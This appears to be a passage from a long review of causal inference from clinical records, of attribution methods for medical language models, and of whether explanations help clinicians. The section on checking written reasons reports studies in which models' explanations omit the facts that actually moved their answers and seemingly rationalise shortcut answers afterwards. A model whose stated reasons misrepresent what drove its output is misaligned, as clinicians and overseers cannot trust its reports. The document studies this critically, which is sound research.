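Treatment depends on severity, as in the example, and doctors often judge severity by looking at the patient. Notes can capture this judgment better than tables of measurements, since a doctor may write "looks unwell", but a doctor in a hurry may write only the treatment order.

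Treatment also changes the measurements that guide the next treatment. Feng, Guo and colleagues describe how clinicians treating sepsis adjust fluids, antibiotics and vasopressors over hours as new readings arrive. The first dose changes the patient's blood pressure, which then influences the decision to give a second. Leaving blood pressure out of the analysis confuses the effect of the second dose with the effect of the low pressure that prompted it, while holding it fixed removes whatever the first dose achieved by raising it. Predicting forward one step at a time avoids both errors if the other conditions hold, because the model recomputes blood pressure after each dose.

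Clinicians often start today's note by copying yesterday's. "Short of breath at rest" can then stay in the record for days after the patient has recovered, so a symptom that a drug relieved appears to come after the drug.

Late entries cause a less obvious problem. The doctor of the woman with heart failure may have learned about the missed tablet only on Wednesday, by asking why she was breathless. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients miss a tablet, that missing it has no effect, and that 30% of all patients deteriorate. Doctors question everyone who deteriorates, so they record all 60 missed tablets in that group, but only 14 of the 140 among patients who stay well. Of the 74 patients with a recorded missed tablet, 81% deteriorated, against 26% of the rest. This association comes entirely from the doctors' questioning, even though every date in the record is correct and the missed tablet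 always came before any deterioration.

A partial safeguard is to store two times for each event. *PatientWM* (Kan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a transition model for intensive care that keeps both the time staff gave a treatment and the time it appeared in the chart. At each step, the model receives only treatments that were already in the chart. For a ranking of triggers, the same rule would remove the false association with missed tablets, but it would also exclude any real trigger that someone recorded late.

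Clinicians also order more tests for patients who worry them, so the presence of a test result predicts trouble, whatever the result.

### Accurate forecasts do not settle it

Suppose nobody recorded severity in the example with the useless drug. The rates of 42% and 18% could then arise because the drug harms patients, or because it does nothing and sicker patients get it. A model built on either explanation would predict equally well.

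Peng and Bui (2026), in *Similar Predictive Fit but Different Latent Dynamics*, found a related gap in recordings of brain activity. They sorted each 30-second stretch of a recording into one of four states and fitted a separate small model to each of 198 people, half of whom had epilepsy. Each model predicted the next state from the earlier ones and kept only the links between states that improved its predictions. The models predicted about equally well in the two groups, with an average AUC of 0.855 for people with epilepsy and 0.861 for the others, but they kept 10.0 of the 16 possible links for people with epilepsy and 5.7 for the others.

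So similar accuracy does not imply similar learned dynamics. But the models describe different people, whose brains may really work differently, which weakens the result. Showing that equally accurate models can rank triggers differently would require rival models of the same patients. Peng and Bui treat the links as predictive, not causal.

### What medical world models test

Researchers increasingly use the term "medical world model" for a learned transition model of patients, especially one that can simulate what follows a chosen treatment. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met a strict definition. They found that most of the evidence in the field was retrospective, limited to one task or preclinical. They insist that forecasting, simulating a treatment, comparing alternatives and planning care are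 separate abilities, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

*EHRWorld* mainly demonstrates forecasting. The simulator received the orders that doctors actually gave and predicted the measurements that followed, from admission to discharge. Its largest version predicted 71.6% of them to within 25% of the recorded value, compared with 67.4% for the general language model GPT-5.2. Its score was nearly as high, 69.7%, for measurements that had changed by more than half between two steps. The paper calls the training "causal", but the procedure only ensures that each prediction uses earlier events and does not address confounding. The paper leaves comparing alternative treatments to future work.

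Kan and colleagues state more explicitly that their model learns what tends to follow an action in practice, "not an interventional treatment-response law", and that the study does not estimate causal effects of treatment. When they removed the treatments from the model's input, its AUC across seven outcomes in MIMIC-III fell from 0.80 to 0.61. In the example above, removing a useless drug from the input would also make the forecasts worse, so this drop does not prove that the model had learned what treatments do.

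They also tested planning by having the model predict the consequences of several possible actions for each decision and rank them. When the doctor's choice was among the options, the model ranked it first 75% of the time, against 69% for the best competitor. This test rewards agreement with what doctors did, whether or not that helped the patient. It is still somewhat informative, because a model that mistook a useful drug for a harmful one would often disagree with doctors.

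Neither study compared a simulated treatment effect with a real one. Feng, Guo and colleagues recommend validation modelled on a target trial, meaning the randomised trial one would have liked to run. One way to do this would be to take a treatment whose effect a trial has already measured, select patients who would have qualified for that trial, simulate both arms and check whether the difference between them matches the trial's result. A match would support the model's estimates for that treatment, but not its estimates for a fall or a missed tablet.

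### A causal graph over notes

*THCM-CAL* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes stronger causal claims about clinical text. The system uses a language model to break each note into short statements, then connects the statements and the diagnosis codes with arrows, within one hospital stay and from one stay to the next. Training chooses the arrows that best predict the next stay's codes, with penalties for each arrow and for loops.

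The model forecast well. On MIMIC-III, 30.0% of the ten codes it was most confident in were correct, compared with 24.5% for the best competing model. Leaving out the part of the graph that covers the statements lowered the model's share to 26.1%. Zhang, Wei and colleagues say the causal structure guards against spurious correlations and write that the model "uncovers clinically meaningful relationships".

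The evidence doesn't support a causal reading, because it includes no comparison of the arrows with known causes. The training also doesn't account for unrecorded common causes. If the notes left out severity, an arrow from the useless drug to the deterioration would improve the predictions, so training would tend to keep it. Forbidding loops doesn't determine an arrow's direction, since either arrow alone, from A to B or from B to A, is free of loops. Between text and codes, the design fixes the direction in advance by allowing arrows from statements to codes but not the reverse. Timing can't determine the direction within a stay, because the statements and codes share one admission date.

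One of their examples is an arrow from the phrase "recurrent aspiration pneumonia" to the code J69.0. The arrow correctly describes hospital paperwork, where a coder reads the phrase and enters the code, but it is wrong as an account of the patient, because the pneumonia led to both the phrase and the code.

### Adjusting for severity, or for a guess at it

The standard remedy is adjustment, the same averaging over the common cause that revealed vancomycin's benefit:

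$$P(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_u P(y \mid a, u) \, P(u).$$

For the useless drug, $u$ is severity, and the risk comes out at 0.30 with or without the drug. This works only for causes that someone has identified and recorded.

If severity is missing from the tables, a language model could try to read it from the notes. Suppose each patient has two notes from before the treatment. The model judges severity from each note separately, is right 80% of the time, and makes independent errors on the two. The patients then fall into four groups:

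| Drug | Reading of note A | Patients | Note B read as severe | Deteriorated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Severe | 340 | 76% | 48% |
| Yes | Mild | 160 | 50% | 30% |
| No | Severe | 160 | 50% | 30% |
| No | Mild | 340 | 24% | 12% |

After adjusting for the reading of note A, the risk among patients read as severe is 48% with the drug and 30% without it. Among those read as mild, it is 30% with the drug and 12% without it. The useless drug still appears to add 18 percentage points of risk, down from 24, so adjusting for a reading that is right four times out of five removes only about a quarter of the error.

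The second note allows a better comparison. Note B reads as severe equally often in the two middle rows, so the two groups contain the same mix of severe and mild patients. One group got the drug and the other didn't, and 30% of patients deteriorated in each.

Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024) turned this idea into a general method in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*. They predict one note's reading from the treatment and the other note's reading, then compare outcomes between patients with the same predicted value. Their motivating case compares clot-busting drugs with blood thinners after a stroke. An irregular heart rhythm may affect both the choice of drug and the outcome, but it appears only in the notes.

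The method requires that both notes date from before the treatment and that they be linked only through the hidden cause and the recorded factors. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.30, using separate texts gave estimates of 1.30 and 1.34, while taking both readings from the same text gave 1.43 and 1.41. Copying text between notes would cause the same problem, because both readings would then come partly from the same text.

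Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith then used real MIMIC-III notes and diagnoses with simulated treatments and outcomes, so they knew the true effect. As a safeguard, they computed an odds ratio that measures how strongly the two readings agree. A ratio near 1 suggests that at least one reading is uninformative, and a very high one suggests that the notes share something besides the diagnosis. They accepted ratios between 1 and 2. In the two combinations of diagnosis and notes that passed this check, the estimates had little bias. Nursing and radiology notes failed it for one heart condition, and some of these patients had other problems, such as lung cancer, that had influenced both notes.

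No test can confirm the method's main conditions, and the safeguard can reject good data. The two notes in the table above meet every condition, yet their odds ratio is 4.5. If half the patients are severe cases, a limit of 2 would reject any such pair of readings if each was right more than about 71% of the time. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith leave the limit to the analyst's judgement. They also assume that nobody acts on the text itself, although they sketch how to relax this assumption. The assumption seems doubtful for heart scan reports, which doctors order to help them decide what to do.

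*Proximal Causal Inference for Time Series from N-of-1 Mobile Device Data* (Cui, Fowler and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to one person followed over time, using past outcomes and future treatments in place of the two notes. An earlier analysis had found that text messaging affected the mood of a patient with bipolar disorder, and the estimated effect was weaker with the new method. The method would be hard to use in a hospital. A future treatment can stand in for a hidden cause only if the current outcome didn't prompt it, and doctors choose tomorrow's treatment by looking at how the patient did today.

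### Sensitivity analysis and trials

Sensitivity analysis doesn't try to remove a hidden cause. It works out how strong one would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a hidden condition is $r$ times as common among patients on the drug and makes deterioration $s$ times as likely. By itself it can multiply the apparent risk by at most

$$\frac{rs}{r + s - 1}.$$

In the example, severe illness is four times as common among patients on the drug (80% versus 20%) and makes deterioration five times as likely. The limit is therefore 20/8, or 2.5. The observed ratio is 42/18, about 2.3, so severity could account for all of it. A clinician can judge whether an unrecorded factor that strong is plausible, but the calculation can't show whether one exists.

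A randomised trial tends to balance hidden causes between groups. If a coin toss decided who got the drug, about half the patients in each group would be severe cases, and about 30% of each group would deteriorate. But Barbero-Mota, Strobl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A tutorial on discovering and quantifying the effect of latent causal sources* that trials cover few treatments, often exclude complicated patients and mostly measure average effects. Nobody would randomly assign many of the candidate triggers either, such as a fall or an infection.

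### Root causes in one patient

The methods so far estimate the effect of one event at a time. Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease*, look for where a patient's trouble began. They treat the body as a chain of variables, each determined by its direct causes plus an independent disturbance:

$$X_i = \sum_j \theta_{ji} X_j + E_i.$$

A root cause is a variable whose own disturbance $E_i$ raised the probability of the diagnosis. Its score is the Shapley value of that disturbance. In this linear setting, the score reduces to $S_i = \delta_i E_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the coefficient of $E_i$ in a logistic regression of the diagnosis on the disturbances.

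For example, let $X_1$ be missed tablets and $X_2$ be retained fluid, each measured as a deviation from its typical value. Suppose $X_2 = 0.8 X_1 + E_2$, and each unit of fluid adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a diagnosis of worsening heart failure. A patient has $X_1 = 2$ and $X_2 = 1.7$. The missed tablets account for 1.6 units of the fluid, which leaves a disturbance of $E_2 = 0.1$. The tablets therefore score 1.5 × 0.8 × 2 = 2.4, and the fluid disturbance scores 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. A regression on $X_1$ and $X_2$ themselves would attribute all 2.55 to the fluid, because only the fluid affects the diagnosis directly.

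The algorithm infers the order of the chain from the data. It finds a variable that is statistically independent of the errors left when it is used to predict the others, places that variable first, subtracts its influence and repeats. This works only if the relationships are linear and contain no loops, and if at most one of the disturbances follows a normal distribution. *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes with the Heteroscedastic Noise Model* (2022) extends the approach to cases where a cause also changes how much a variable fluctuates. In *Counterfactual Formulation of Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease* (2023), Strobl redefines a root cause by comparing the patient with an imagined typical person, because he thinks clinicians reason that way.

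The original method also requires the disturbances to be independent, which rules out unrecorded common causes. If severity were missing from the example with the useless drug, it would become part of the drug's disturbance, and the drug would look like a root cause. The method further requires that the diagnosis not affect any other variable, but in a hospital a diagnosis leads to new tests and treatments.

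Barbero-Mota and colleagues describe a related method scaled up to structured records from a whole institution. It extracted 2,000 independent hidden sources from the records of patients with lung disease and selected those that predicted lung cancer. These included 92% of the cancer's established causes. Of the 20 most predictive sources, 6 were established causes, 10 had some support in the literature and 4 had none. These results are encouraging, but Barbero-Mota and colleagues acknowledge that recovering known causes doesn't validate the unfamiliar sources.

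### A ranking as a pointer

Despite all these objections, a ranking can help a reviewer decide where to look first in hundreds of pages, even if it doesn't identify a cause. In the example with the useless drug, a reviewer who starts at the prescription may well find that the doctor wrote it because of how ill the patient was.

Barbero-Mota and colleagues report that a billing code for toxic maculopathy, a rare eye condition, was among the sources that predicted the autoimmune disease lupus. The condition doesn't lead to lupus, and many of these patients probably didn't have it. Doctors were entering the code so that insurers would pay for eye screening in people who had taken hydroxychloroquine, a lupus drug, for years. The attribution wasn't medically useful, but following it up revealed something true about the patients and the record. The tutorial presents the method's results as a way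 to generate hypotheses, and they are suited to that purpose.

A ranking used this way needs a label that fits its purpose. "Entries to check first" is defensible for the useless drug, but "likely triggers" could lead a doctor to stop a treatment that the patient needs. The ranking also has to be more useful than simpler aids, such as a list of the last two days' events in date order, which makes no causal claim and takes almost no effort to produce.

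## How accurate are causal attributions when the right answer is known?

A list of "entries to check first" is useful only if the right entries are near the top. Researchers can't check this directly on a real clinical note because nobody knows what produced the model's output. Instead, they either score the ranking by deleting words and seeing how the output changes, or build artificial cases in which they planted the cause themselves.

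### Scoring a ranking by deletion

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the masking scores used in the diagnosis coding study, don't require a known answer. But occlusion and LIME also produce their rankings by deleting words, so a high score may only show that two deletion procedures agree. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) report this objection from earlier critics, who regard such tests as attribution methods themselves. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents image attributions made by optimising the test curves directly. Such a method should score well even if the network treats damaged images quite differently from whole ones.

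The result also depends on what replaces the deleted parts. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods is highly sensitive to this choice. The same problem occurs with text. In one comparison in Delaunay's *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), LIME had the best comprehensiveness when the test deleted words, and Kernel SHAP had the best when the test replaced them with a placeholder. The margins were small, but papers often name a best method based on similarly small margins.

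Some tests blank out part of each word's vector in proportion to its score instead of deleting whole words. These tests can remove
 different amounts of information for a method that gives many words middling scores and one that gives a few words high scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that this can penalise methods unfairly, and corrects for the expected amount removed.

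Redundancy can make a test impossible to pass. Sensitivity-n, for example, requires the scores of any group of words to add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. In the earlier example, where either "septic shock" or "norepinephrine" is enough, removing one phrase changes nothing, so each must score 0. But removing both changes the output by 0.8, so the same two scores must also add up to 0.8.

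### When two models get the same score

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are based on the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall in a model's output as words are removed one by one in ranked order. Edin and colleagues found a further problem with this measure, which is that the highest and lowest scores any ranking can reach differ from model to model.

Their example has two models that simply add up points for four features. With clinical labels added, the points are:

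| Finding in the note | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Stiff neck | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Headache | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Rash | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Both models give 1.0 to a note with all four findings, and the points each model assigns to the findings are the correct attributions. For model A, removing the findings in the correct order (rash, stiff neck, fever, headache) produces cumulative falls in output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. For model B the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both rankings are perfect, but model B gets the better score because it relies on fewer findings.

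The remedy is to work out the best and worst possible scores for each model and text, and rescale:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{lowest}}{\mathrm{highest} - \mathrm{lowest}}.$$

The lowest possible scores are 0.50 for model A and 0.35 for model B. After rescaling, both perfect rankings get 1, and imperfect rankings are easier to compare. For example, a ranking for model A that swaps stiff neck and fever, which differ by only 0.1, has a raw score of 0.725. A ranking for model B that puts stiff neck ahead of headache has the same raw score, although headache counts seven times as much. The rescaled scores are 0.90 for model A's ranking and 0.68 for model B's.

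In real networks, the limits differ at least as much. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first and poor for the second. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the more faithful explanations. On one news dataset, the rank correlation between the models' order before and after rescaling was only 0.25. Rescaling mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within a single model, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare unscaled scores across models, and the conclusions drawn from those comparisons need rechecking.

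A hospital choosing between attribution methods for a model it already has can probably skip the rescaling, but a developer who claims that a new model is easier to explain than an old one needs it. Exact limits require trying every possible order of deletion, so Edin and colleagues approximate them with a search whose running time grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. With that scaling, an average discharge summary of 1,485 tokens would take nearly an hour and a half for a single code.

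Even a rescaled score of 1 means only that no other order of deletion would have scored higher. The score concerns what caused the model's output, as measured by deletion, and is not evidence about the patient.

### Planted sentences and code words

Delaunay's audit includes two tests with planted answers. The models it covers write no text and return a probability for each option on a fixed list, such as "immediate", "urgent" or "non-urgent". The first model of this type appeared in September 2026, and companies already use such models for automated triage.

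The first test used 300 short, program-generated descriptions of emergency patients. Each contains neutral background and one or two sentences that determine the correct urgency, such as "Blood pressure is 68/40 mmHg with cold, clammy skin". A third of the descriptions also contain an alarming sentence with no diagnostic value, for instance that the family is extremely worried. Delaunay calls these distractions confounders, though they involve no confounding in the statistical sense.

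The main comparison used a small model with 0.8 billion parameters and only the cases it classified correctly. For each description, Delaunay took as many top-ranked words as the planted clinical material contains and counted where they fell. The first figure in each cell is for the three-way question about urgency and the second for a yes-or-no question about immediate care:

| Method | Top words in the clinical sentences (%) | Top words in the distracting sentence (%) |
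|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 55.1 / 56.1 | 15.9 / 11.6 |
| LIME | 50.0 / 52.0 | 13.2 / 13.0 |
| Kernel SHAP | 48.3 / 48.7 | 14.4 / 18.9 |
| Random order | 32.5 / 33.5 | 25.9 / 24.9 |

All three methods beat a random order, but not by much. Roughly half of the words they ranked highest were outside the sentences that justified the answer. The distracting sentences contained fewer of the top words than expected by chance. For three larger models, each tested on only 12 descriptions, between 48% and 57% of the top words were in the clinical sentences.

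These percentages are not quite error rates, because a perfect score would require even "is" and "with" in the clinical sentences to outrank every word elsewhere. More importantly, the planted sentences justify the correct label, but the model may have based its output on something else. In one description, a woman "presents to the emergency department" and has been seizing for over five minutes. Kernel SHAP gave "seizing" 0.27 and "emergency" 0.22. The scoring counts "emergency" as a mistake, but a small model could well respond to that word. So the test has the same limitation as the comparison with annotators' evidence spans. It measures whether attributions agree with good medical reasons, which may differ from what the model used.

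The second test avoids this. Delaunay took routine notes that the models rated as non-urgent, with a probability of "immediate" below 0.02, and inserted meaningless code words such as "velvet" and "cobalt". An instruction told the model to answer "immediate" if certain code words appeared. When the model obeyed, the code words were the cause of its output beyond reasonable doubt, because no medical knowledge connects velvet with an emergency. These are the shares of the true code words that each method placed at the top, with 22 to 28 trials per row:

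| Rule | Occlusion | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two is enough | 71% | 89% | 100% |
| Any of three is enough | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two are needed | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| One code word, plus an inactive decoy | 96% | 100% | 100% |

As expected, occlusion is less accurate when either of two words is sufficient for the prediction, because deleting one leaves the other in place. Its accuracy doesn't drop to zero, since the deletion still shifts the probability slightly, often enough to rank the deleted word above the rest of the note.

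Kernel SHAP found every code word, but its scores can't show whether either word was enough or both were needed. Delaunay therefore also measured interactions between pairs of words. The simplest version compares four runs:

$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither}).$$

With the earlier numbers, the result is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 if either phrase is enough on its own. If both are needed, it is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = +0.8, and if each adds half, it is 0. A negative value means the phrases are redundant, and a positive value means they work together.

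This worked less well when the output was close to 1, because even a large loss of evidence then barely changes the probability. For example, a fall in the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. When any one of three code words was enough, a related measure that averages over more combinations identified the full pattern in 57% of trials using probabilities and 89% using log-odds. When two words were both needed, probabilities did slightly better (100% against 92%).

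The code words give the clearest evidence so far that some attribution methods can recover the cause of an output, but they are about as easy a case as one could design. A single word moves the probability from almost 0 to almost 1 in a note of a few sentences, whereas a prediction of death from a full record may depend on dozens of weak signals. The results also leave out the trials in which a model did not follow the rule, which were about two-thirds of the trials for the smallest model. It seems fair to conclude that a method that fails this test will also fail on a discharge summary, but that passing it is not enough to show that a method works on one.

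### Rewriting the whole text

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that includes what the same writer would have written if one symptom had been different. Real records lack these alternative texts, but the researchers can produce them because they control the process that writes both versions.

One of its three datasets concerns disease detection. Equations with random noise pick a disease and then the symptoms that follow from it. The language model GPT-4o turns the symptoms into a post of about 311 words, following a narrative outline taken from a medical forum and a few invented facts about the writer. To create the counterfactual post, the researchers change one symptom, use the equations to update anything that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the post again with the same noise, outline and invented facts. The reference effect is the difference between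 the explained model's outputs on the two posts.

An explanation method has to estimate that effect from the original post. Toker and colleagues measured its error, where 0 is perfect, and how often it put two changes in the right order of effect. On the disease data, averaged over the models they explained, the results included:

| Method | Error | Right order |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a network trained to predict the disease | 0.36 | 0.75 |
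| Matching on predicted symptoms and other concepts | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's vectors | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactual text written by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Matching finds an existing post that resembles the original but has the changed symptom, then compares the model's outputs on the two. Even the best version got a quarter of the comparisons wrong. Erasure, which is related to the procedure Jordan and Shetty applied to chest pain, did no better than guessing.

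The last row is the most surprising, since asking a language model to rewrite a note without a symptom seems the natural way to get a counterfactual. This approach had beaten matching on an older benchmark of restaurant reviews, in which people had written the counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well there because they are good at imitating how people edit a text. But their own benchmark may favour matching, because the matched posts come from the same generator as the reference posts. In hospital records, the most similar patient without a headache may differ in ways that were not recorded.

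The benchmark also tests rankings of symptoms over the whole dataset. For one network, the three symptoms with the largest true effects were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. The best of the matching methods found all three but swapped the last two. ConceptSHAP, which applies Shapley values to concepts, found only dizziness, and the other two symptoms in its top three were nasal congestion and weakness.

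All these effects are on a model's output. In this dataset the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom can change the prediction but never the disease. Toker and colleagues also say that their causal graphs are not meant to mirror the real world, and the posts imitate patients describing themselves online. The methods may therefore rank differently on hospital notes, though the task is unlikely to be easier there.

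### Checking a model's written reasons

One can test a language model's written reasons in a similar way. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) took 30 questions from a medical licensing exam, each about an imaginary patient. For each fact about the patient, they had GPT-4o rewrite the question without it and measured how much the tested model's answers shifted over 50 responses. They also counted how often the model's explanations implied that the fact had mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

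GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. There were so few questions that the uncertainty is large (0.05 to 0.65 for GPT-4o), and the ranking of the three means little. All three models are now old.

One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight and refuses hospital meals. Of the facts reported, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, but the explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

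Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a simpler test on six models and 150 exam questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The figure was 21% when the original answer was correct and 40% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that models reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

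A well-written exam question contains several clues to the right answer, so removing one should often change nothing. Wrong answers tend to be unstable and may flip after any edit, or even when someone repeats the question. The data fit this explanation, since removals changed the answer more often on hard questions and where a model's answers already varied between runs. The test also ignores any shift in probability that leaves the final choice unchanged. Bolla and colleagues describe it as a test of how sensitive the output is, which is a safer reading than the claim that three-quarters of the cited reasons played no part in the answer.

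In their worked example, a model cited DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism as reasons for its answer about a newborn, and the test counted both as causal. But both appear to be the model's own conclusions rather than facts in the case, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

Matton and colleagues have a better design, because they measure shifts in the whole distribution of answers and look for influential facts that the explanation left out. But they still remove one fact at a time, and they acknowledge that their method can fail when facts are correlated. Both studies used roughly paragraph-length exam questions, in which nearly every detail is included for a reason. Hospital notes are far more repetitive, so single removals would probably underestimate influence even more.

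*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes this kind of faithfulness from the ability to name a realistic change in the patient that would make a different answer appropriate. A model could correctly report that low blood pressure led it to advise admission, and still be wrong about what reading would make it safe to send the patient home.

### Judging causes in the patient

Known answers about what caused a change in a patient come mostly from simulations, such as the diabetes simulator, whose equations determine which insulin dose lowered the glucose. Another approach tests whether a model can identify evidence that can't support a causal claim.

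Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, gave six language models short reports from clinical trials, each followed by a statement to judge. In one report, 8 of 20 wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with silver sulfadiazine cream, and the accompanying statement was that the cream accelerates healing. There was no comparison group, so the wounds might have healed as fast without the cream. The report therefore neither supports nor refutes the statement.

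The models' accuracy on such items ranged from 0.07 to 0.77, with an average just under one half. But when Jullien and colleagues asked directly whether the lack of a comparison group meant the result did not prove that the cream works, five of the six models were right at least 95% of the time. The models could recognise the rule when it was stated but often did not apply it unprompted. Some correct answers rejected the claim for a bad reason, that a 40% healing rate seemed too low. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 0.22 to 0.64 but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.32 to 0.24.

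The exact figures may be unreliable because there were only ten causal items. The published template also labels these items as contradictions, while the discussion treats "neutral" as the correct answer, so the scoring may have penalised some sound responses. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

The study tests judgement about treatments, and doesn't show what drove the models' answers. It matters for ranking triggers because a patient's record usually has the same gap as the wound report. It shows that the patient took a drug and then got worse, but includes no comparison patient. A language model asked to name the trigger could therefore make the same error. Since the models did so well when the question mentioned the missing comparison, a simple precaution would be to ask separately, for each proposed trigger, what the record shows about similar patients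 without it.

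## Do explanations help clinicians judge and review a model's output?

A faithful explanation may still not help the doctor who reads it. Researchers have measured usefulness in four ways. Some ask clinicians whether an explanation makes them trust the model more or understand it better. Others record how often clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, or how long the work takes.

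Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. Trust is the easiest to measure, because a questionnaire is enough, but more trust is an improvement only if the advice deserves it. Suppose a doctor acts on 70% of correct alerts and 30% of false ones. Then someone adds an explanation that makes every alert more convincing, and the doctor acts on 90% of the correct alerts and 50% of the false ones. The effect depends on how often the model is right:

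| Correct alerts out of 100 | Right decisions without the explanation | Right decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 82 |
| 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 30 | 70 | 62 |

Even in the first row, the doctor now acts on 10 false alerts instead of 6. In the last row the number rises from 21 to 35, and the doctor's decisions get worse overall. The last row is plausible, because systems that watch for rare emergencies often raise more false alerts than correct ones. The table counts all errors equally, although ignoring a patient who is getting worse usually does more harm than an unnecessary bedside visit. To help at any level of accuracy, an explanation has to make false alerts less convincing as well as making correct ones more convincing.

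Explanations don't always raise clinicians' trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which clear and relevant explanations could raise trust, but confusing ones could leave it unchanged or lower it.

### What clinicians prefer

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of explanation in a study of 39 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems. The model, a recurrent network, predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Its 55 inputs are vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details, and it does not use clinical notes.

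Each participant saw five invented patients, based on real ones, whom the model had rated as high-risk. For each patient, they saw all three explanations in random order. The attribution used integrated gradients to score each measurement at each time. The counterfactual replaced as few of the patient's measurements as possible with values from other patients until the predicted risk dropped out of the top 5%. The rule listed conditions, such as a heart rate above 92, that together kept the patient in the top 5% for almost any values of the other measurements.

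Participants rated on a scale from −2 to +2 whether each explanation had increased their trust in the prediction and their understanding of the model. They also listed the five features that they thought best showed the patient was at high risk, and could revise the list after each explanation:

| Explanation | Trust | Understanding | Average changes to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
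| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Attributions did best on all three, but the differences were small. When participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see several types together, and 30 preferred an attribution that showed only the top few features.

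Brown and colleagues recommend that developers give priority to attributions. Their study can't show whether attributions lead to better decisions, because it included no false alerts. An expert had checked that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants had no reason to reject the model's advice. Participants also reported their own understanding. It would have been a stricter test to have them predict how the model's output would change if a patient's data changed.

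The last column of the table is the most interesting because participants were listing signs of danger in the patient, while integrated gradients measure what moved the model's output. Some participants changed their minds about the patient because of a fact about the model. Brown and colleagues see this as a useful second opinion, and it may be one, but only when what moved the model's output is also a sign of danger in the patient. In the vancomycin example, a doctor who did the same would count the antibiotic as a danger.

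The study of *CHiRPE*, a system that predicts the risk of psychosis from transcripts of clinical interviews, also measured preference. The developers worked with clinicians to design new ways of presenting SHAP values, and 28 clinical experts strongly preferred the versions organised around symptoms, especially those that combined a graph with a written summary. These formats are probably easier to read, but the preference for them does not show that they help clinicians notice wrong predictions.

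*Explaining alerts from a pediatric risk prediction model using clinical text* (2025) describes a tool for children's wards that is closer to the attention maps discussed so far. It is meant to explain alerts from pCART, an existing model that flags children at risk of deterioration. Using 39,406 admissions to a Wisconsin hospital, the researchers trained a transformer to read the notes from the 12 hours before each pCART score and predict whether pCART had flagged the child. They then highlighted the phrases that received the most attention, which included "rapid breathing", "grunting", "distension" and "fall risk". The transformer distinguished flagged from unflagged cases with an AUC of 0.805.

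The team says these phrases demonstrate "excellent face validity", which is another name for plausibility. The highlights come from a second model, a transformer that predicts pCART's alerts. Even if they described the transformer perfectly, they wouldn't show why pCART raised the alert, and an AUC of 0.805 means the two models sometimes disagree. The highlights might still be useful as a quick summary of what staff have written about a child whose condition is worrying. It would be fair to label them "notes to read with this alert" but not "reasons for this alert".

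### When the model is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment on wrong advice. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged for each patient how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

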